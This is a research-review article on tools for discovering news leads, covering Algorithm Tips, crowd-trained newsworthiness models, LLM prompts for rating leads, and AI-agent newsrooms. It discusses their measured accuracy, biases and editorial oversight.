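The crowd was also not asked about discrimination, although the journalists were especially interested in algorithms that could discriminate against individuals. One participant contrasted a lead about a pretrial risk assessment with the many leads about algorithms for subjects like water quality, which do not rank people. Diakopoulos and colleagues suggest adding ratings for bias and discrimination, and perhaps for whether a system affects people's legal rights or wrongly denies them benefits. They also suggest asking raters for fuller explanations, hiring more raters, or having an outlet's own audience rate the leads. They did not systematically compare the crowd's scores with the journalists' own. Nishal and Diakopoulos (2022) later did this for scientific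 papers in *From Crowd Ratings to Predictive Models of Newsworthiness to Support Science Journalism*.

### The dispute over what counts as an algorithm

The tool still used its broad 2017 definition of an algorithm, which included paper flowcharts. Some participants expected leads about software, or even artificial intelligence, and found the others uninteresting. A data journalist at an international news agency called the definition technically accurate but too broad for reporting.

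The later count by Lee and colleagues shows how much this choice mattered. Of the 716 entries, 511 (71.4%) gave no indication that the algorithm ran in software. Another 187 (26.1%) described software or an automated process, and only 18 (2.5%) described machine learning. A journalist looking for leads about artificial intelligence would have had to read about 40 entries to find one.

A narrower definition would save that time but could remove some of the most important leads. For example, 10 of the 11 algorithms concerning families showed no sign of running in software, but a form that scores a family can harm people even on paper. The documents may also leave out technical details, so an algorithm that looks like a checklist could run in software.

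Diakopoulos and colleagues favour keeping the broad definition and letting users filter for the narrower one. The database that Trielli and colleagues described in 2017 recorded whether each algorithm ran in software, which such a filter needs to know. The filter would still miss software that the agency's document did not mention.

### Skewed coverage and personalised leads

Participants had few ethical worries about the tool. One saw it as a specialised search engine and said that users still decided whether and how to report on a lead. This is a reasonable answer for the leads users receive, but it does not address the algorithms that the tool never finds.

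The participant who had compared the tool to Twitter did raise that problem. If reporters relied heavily on Algorithm Tips, the sites it scanned and the terms it searched for might affect which stories they wrote. The review process could also skew the leads. The student took 25 of her 35 ranked documents from federal agencies, so local algorithms had fewer chances to become leads, however many there were. The relevance model also favoured documents worded like those the team had already labelled relevant. If an agency described its algorithm in unusual language, the search could miss the document or the model could rank it low. Lee and colleagues caution that the database may not be representative of all government algorithms. Nobody can say how large the skew is without a complete list to compare the database with.

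Some participants wanted the tool to adapt to them. One asked for a way to block certain types of lead, and the freelancer wanted to move uninteresting leads to the bottom of the list. A tool that learned from such feedback could save users' attention. It could also use different definitions of news, and of an algorithm, for a local reporter and a national one.

Personalisation could hide leads a journalist would later want, because journalists may dismiss leads for temporary reasons. The freelancer was not very interested in COVID-19 reopening rules "at the moment", but software that records only the dismissal might keep hiding similar leads after the freelancer's interests changed. Diakopoulos and colleagues also point out that personalisation could make the tool less useful for background research. Participants had learned how widely governments use algorithms partly by seeing ones they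 had not looked for. Personalised leads, like configurable tools, could also bias coverage. A filter that the journalist sets, such as the state filter one participant requested, avoids part of the problem because the journalist can see it and switch it off. The team did not build or test a personalised version.

### What the leads cost and what they produced

The service cost about $800 a month to run, mostly for labour. At the later average of nine leads a week, that is roughly $20 a lead, of which the five crowd workers received $2.50. This is cheap compared with an investigation, but the cost is ongoing, and the study depended on a grant from the National Science Foundation. In 2021 the team considered the human work unavoidable because automation could not produce leads of acceptable quality without oversight. That judgement predates the work with newer language models in *LLM-Assisted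 News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025).

The team used the relevance model to find more leads in the same number of hours. They suggest that a longer-running service might instead keep the number of leads constant and reduce the student's hours, or have her use the saved time to write blog posts about the leads. The service continued after the trial, and in June 2022 Lee and colleagues wrote that the database was still being updated.

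The trial does not show how much reporting the money bought, because it had no comparison group of journalists working without the tool and the team did not count published stories that came from its leads. Diakopoulos and colleagues conclude that the tool reduced the effort of monitoring government algorithms, but they relied on what participants told them and did not measure the time saved. Eight weeks was also too short to expect many finished investigations. The team recommends longer studies in which reporters reconstruct how they first came across the stories they published.

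## From crowd ratings to language models, 2022–2026

For Algorithm Tips, the team paid five workers to rate each new lead. Nishal and Diakopoulos wanted to pay for one batch of ratings and use it to train a model that could score any number of new documents. They chose to focus on science journalism, specifically on papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before peer review. arXiv received more than 15,000 papers in June 2021, and papers posted there seldom come with a press release.

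### Training a model on crowd ratings

The researchers selected 500 computer science papers from 2021. Three crowd workers rated each paper on four news values: relevance to current issues, size of impact, how strongly positive or negative that impact would be, and potential for controversy. The researchers averaged the three ratings for each value, then averaged the four results into a score from 1 to 5. They labelled papers that scored above 3 as newsworthy. For example, a paper on facial recognition with averages of 4, 3.67, 3.33 and 4 would score 3.75 and be labelled newsworthy.

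The model learned to predict this label from a paper's subject category, its readability score, whether the researchers had shared their data or code, and a list of 768 numbers that represent the meaning of the text. It can then estimate, without any ratings, the probability that a new paper belongs in the newsworthy group, and it ranks papers by that probability.

To test the rankings, two professional science journalists rated 55 other papers and gave 15 of them (27%) an average rating above 3. The model's precision at 10 was 0.8, meaning that eight of its top ten papers were among those 15, while a random ten would include about three. Its precision at 15 was 0.67, or ten papers, and none of the next five on its list were among the 15. Ranking the papers by the crowd's own ratings, the kind the model had learned from, put six of the 15 in the top ten, so the model did better by only two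 papers.

The two journalists often disagreed. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking, and the crowd's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the journalists' average. When the researchers used the model to sort papers into newsworthy and not newsworthy, it picked every paper that one journalist had rated above 3, but only 60% of those the other had rated above 3. It also picked 16 papers whose average rating from the journalists was too low to count as newsworthy, which is why Nishal and Diakopoulos recommend using it to rank papers and not to discard them.

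Crowd workers could not judge everything that mattered to the journalists. Their ratings of surprise had almost no relation to the journalists' judgements, probably because a reader has to know a field to recognise what is new in it. The researchers therefore dropped surprise from the training survey. They based that decision on the same 55 papers they later used to test the model, so its precision on new papers could be lower. The journalists also thought about headlines, audiences and larger stories. One found a paper surveying recommendation methods dull in itself but a good start for a story about algorithms that exploit personal data.

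### What science journalists did with the scores

Nishal, Sinchai and Diakopoulos (2023), in *Understanding Practices around Computational News Discovery Tools*, put a version of this newsworthiness score into a prototype and interviewed eleven science journalists while they used it. The prototype covered about 18,500 computer science papers from 2022. It also showed an outlet relevance score, the average similarity between a paper and the 10% of an outlet's past stories closest to it, so a paper on privacy could score well for a magazine that covers privacy only occasionally. For each paper, the language model GPT-3 suggested three headlines as possible angles.

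The journalists liked being able to rank and filter papers. Some deliberately looked at the lowest-ranked papers, and one became more confident in the ranking after finding only technical details of machine learning there. The suggested angles helped them with papers they could not follow. One freelancer saw nothing of interest in a title until she read an angle about differences by race in COVID-19 projections. The journalists also welcomed an alternative to press releases, of which one journalist received fifty a day. Most knew that GPT-3's output could include made-up information and expected to check the angles.

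A score's usefulness depended on the journalist's situation. A reporter at a general news outlet considered a paper old after a few days, while a freelancer who also wrote for science magazines would go back two years. Freelancers gained most from the outlet relevance score because they pitch to several outlets. Three reporters with more than a decade of experience paid little attention to the newsworthiness score at first. Two newcomers, whose pitches editors had recently rejected as too narrow, hoped to learn from the scores.

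Several worried about what would happen if everyone used the same tool. One expected journalists to avoid the suggested angles because they would assume competitors were using them. Two looked for papers with middling scores, hoping for stories that others had missed. Some also worried that low-ranked research would lose public attention, but pointed out that press offices and prestigious journals already skew coverage.

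One participant said he would check the tool every week if it gave him two stories a year. By that standard, about 50 of 52 visits could produce nothing, so he would accept even low precision as long as each visit was short. He was reacting to a prototype in an interview of about an hour, and Nishal and colleagues did not test whether anyone would keep using the tool.

### Writing news values into a prompt

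A language model can follow a written description of what a journalist wants, so developers no longer need hundreds of labelled examples. Nick Hagar, Ethan Silver, Clare Spencer and Diakopoulos, all at Northwestern, tested this in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*. Their beat was the use of generative AI in newsrooms. They wanted a model to read trade articles, list each use of the technology they mentioned (a "use case") and rate it as a possible lead.

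Their prompt asks the model to consider whether a use case is relevant to current issues, could affect many people, could cause controversy, and would make sense to a general audience. The last criterion counts double. The model then gives a rating from 1 to 5. The prompt contains no formula, but if a person applied the weights literally, the calculation would be:

rating = (timeliness + impact + controversy + 2 × general appeal) ÷ 5.

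A use case that scored 5 on each of the first three values and 1 on general appeal would get 3.4, while one that scored 3 on each of those values and 5 on general appeal would get 3.8. An editor can read this preference for general appeal in the prompt and change it in a minute, which is impossible with the 768 numbers in the earlier model. But the editor cannot be sure that the language model weighs the criteria as instructed.

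Three of the researchers read 20 articles and found 75 use cases, which they also rated. They then compared five OpenAI models with these results, using F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of the model's finds that were correct) with recall (the share of the 75 that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The model o3 found 72 of the 75 and added seven that the researchers had not listed, giving it a precision of 0.91 (72/79), a recall of 0.96 (72/75) and an F1 of 0.94.

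| Model | Found, of 75 | Wrong finds | F1 | Rating matched the human average | Rating within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72 | 7 | 0.94 | 44% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 65 | 2 | 0.92 | 46% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 11 | 0.86 | 16% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 7 | 0.77 | 14% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 24 | 0.75 | 37% | 80% |

The ratings were much less accurate than the extraction, and the share within one point overstates their accuracy because the human averages lay close together. Based on the errors that Hagar and colleagues report, a program that gave every use case the same average rating would have had a typical error of about 0.67 points, compared with 1.0 for o3. However, such a program could not rank the use cases, while o3's ratings matched the human pattern to some extent (a correlation of 0.52).

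The three researchers also disagreed with one another on the ratings. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.034 to 0.290 between pairs of researchers. Because they disagreed, no model could match all three.

### One week on a real beat

The researchers then ran o3 once a day for a week on articles from Google Alerts. It processed 89 articles and extracted 274 use cases. One researcher, who also reported on this beat, examined a random sample of 20. That researcher's ratings matched the model's exactly in 26.7% of cases and came within one point in 46.7%. These percentages correspond to 4 and 7 out of 15, so five of the 20 seem to be missing from the comparison.

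To see whether o3 could sort leads for a busy reporter, the researchers counted any rating of 4 or more as high. Precision and recall were both 0.50. The reporter gave a high rating to half of the use cases that o3 rated highly, and o3 missed half of those the reporter rated highly. Three use cases were both highly rated and new to the reporter, a benefit for someone who already knew the subject well. With so few cases, one or two different judgements would change these figures considerably.

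A run cost about 15 cents, or roughly a dollar for the week's 274 use cases. Each Algorithm Tips lead had cost about $20, but most of that paid people to remove mistakes and write summaries. Here the reporter has to do that work, and would need about four and a half hours a week to spend one minute on each use case.

### Why good extraction does not bring good judgement

A model needs only the article to extract a use case. It is prompted to list uses that the article explicitly mentions, and a reader can check each one against the text. A reporter deciding whether a use case deserves a story also considers what other outlets have published, which claims are common on the beat, and whether there is enough detail to start reporting.

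The errors fit this explanation. Whenever o3 rated a use case higher than the reporter did, the description was vague. A phrase such as "AI-driven investigative tools" might lead to a story after more reporting, but the reporter wanted to know who had built what, where it was in use and whom to call. The prompt may have contributed to these high ratings, because it calls for details about each use case but its criteria for newsworthiness do not lower the rating when those details are missing. When o3 rated a use case too low, it had given too little weight to practical effects compared with technical innovation. Four use cases in the sample were duplicates, because the model read each article separately and so could not detect repeats.

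Newer models have since replaced all five, so these scores don't show what AI can do in late 2026. Developers could also fix some of the errors fairly simply, by comparing new use cases with earlier ones, adding a criterion for concrete detail, or giving the model the reporter's past stories. GPT-5 was the most recent of the five and made the most wrong finds, so a newer model is not necessarily better at a given prompt. Even a much stronger model would need to learn the judgement of a particular reporter or newsroom, because its users have no common standard for what is newsworthy.

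### Learning from what newspapers have covered

A newsroom's own standard can be drawn from its past coverage. Spangher and colleagues trained their San Francisco Chronicle models using 13,089 policy proposals that the city's Board of Supervisors had discussed over ten years. The newspaper had covered 1,105 of them. This approach requires no prompt or crowd ratings, but it assumes that past patterns will continue and that journalists broadly agree on what to cover.

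A model that learns from past coverage could repeat its omissions. Words such as "housing" and "cannabis" were more common in proposals that the Chronicle covered, while "lawsuit", "settlement" and "contract" were more common in the rest. Most settlements may well be routine, but a model that learns this pattern could rank one that conceals a scandal low. The board also spent an average of 7.7 minutes on proposals that got coverage and 2.1 minutes on the others. Journalists told the researchers that councils sometimes put important policies in parts of the meeting with little discussion, and a model that treats long discussion as a sign of news would help hide them.

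Journalists still found the results useful. The models scored an F1 of 0.68 at identifying policies that journalists considered newsworthy. Some of the training labels were probably wrong because the program that matched articles to proposals also made errors. A "missed" proposal could therefore be one the Chronicle had covered.

The 31 homepage models in *NewsHomepages* instead learn from layout, by comparing two neighbouring articles to see which one the editors made larger or placed higher. On the San Francisco proposals, for example, the Weather Channel's model favoured environmental policy. Of the journalists who saw the results, 81% said they were impressed and would consider using such a system. The researchers acknowledge that they had no rankings by the outlets' editors to check the results against, and some of the models were poor even at predicting their own outlet's homepage.

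A homepage also contains only stories that the outlet decided to publish. The model can learn that editors preferred a housing story to a sports story, but its data excludes the leads they rejected or failed to notice. An editor who writes a prompt can at least correct for omissions that somebody has already recognised, by asking for settlements or for policies that pass without discussion. Past coverage still influences the results, because language models learn from large amounts of published text, including news.

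### Agents that choose the news

Hagar and colleagues concluded from their week on the beat that language models should extend what journalists can do, and that people should judge the leads. By 2026 some publishers were no longer following that advice. They were using AI agents, in which a language model plans and carries out steps such as searching, reading and writing with little or no human direction.

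*Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026), a report for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, cites a database that lists about 30 of these newsrooms. The American site RuntimeWire published a story about rogue AI agents at OpenAI three hours before Wired did. Its founder, Ryan Merket, had noticed the disclosure in a conference transcript and decided it was newsworthy. He gave the transcript to his agents, and the first version of the story appeared about six minutes later. This reverses the division of labour in computational news discovery, since a person found the lead and software did the rest. The story was a success for automated reporting, but it also supports Diakopoulos's view that people should judge leads.

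Redazione Zero, an Italian general news site, shows that a news outlet can operate without a person judging each lead. Every morning two agents, one using Anthropic's models and the other OpenAI's, gather news independently. The system then selects and writes stories according to a public charter, and other agents check the articles and can block them. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not select or approve any story.

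It is much harder to say whether the agents choose well. *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) mentions four published corrections and notes that Kahn's report does not independently audit the outlets' accuracy. The article is a summary of Kahn's report, drafted by AI and edited by Abu-Fadel. Corrections would reveal errors in the stories the agents chose, but not which stories they should have chosen. Salmeri has also kept much of the editorial judgement for himself. The charter bans crime and court reporting, so no agent can select a court story, however important, whereas an editor would decide case by case.

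Automated selection is easiest to justify in places that nobody would otherwise cover. According to Abu-Fadel, the Croatian site Moj Kraj draws on more than 2,000 sources for over 124 localities. Software scores about 100 drafts a day, and only 20 to 30 pass the threshold for publication. A small staff could not read all those sources. When the alternative is no coverage, an automated selection may be worth having even if an experienced editor would improve it, provided the stories are accurate.

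Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026), in *Robo-Reporters*, tested AI agents as gatekeepers. The experiment gives only indirect evidence about how agents choose leads, because the researchers chose the topics and the agents selected only the sources. The researchers gave four agent designs, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, 50 journalism tasks, including checking claims, building timelines and researching conflicts of interest. Accuracy ranged from 70.6% to 84.7% and was highest for the design with separate researcher, writer and editor agents, but the differences among the four designs were not statistically significant.

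The experiment does bear on whether people can supervise such choices. One design consulted an average of 15 sources per task and cited 4.2. Kraishan and colleagues compare this to a human editor discarding most of what comes in, but the proportion does not show that the agent discarded the right sources. They could not calculate this proportion for the other three designs because the software did not record which sources the agents had consulted. An editor using one of those designs would see which sources the agent cited but have no record of those it consulted and did not cite.

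Other publishers have a person review stories at the end. The Belgian publisher Mediahuis is testing a chain of agents for routine news, in which one might scan feeds from parliament and another write the story. A human editor makes the final decision, according to Aspen Digital. At Montreal's Journal Métro, the editor-in-chief is the only human employee and verifies every draft. This review can stop a bad story, but an editor who sees only finished drafts cannot notice a good lead that the agents rejected. The science journalists who scrolled to the bottom of the rankings were checking for rejected leads like these. That takes time, and the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* reports that the extra work from AI seems to be falling on already overworked editors.
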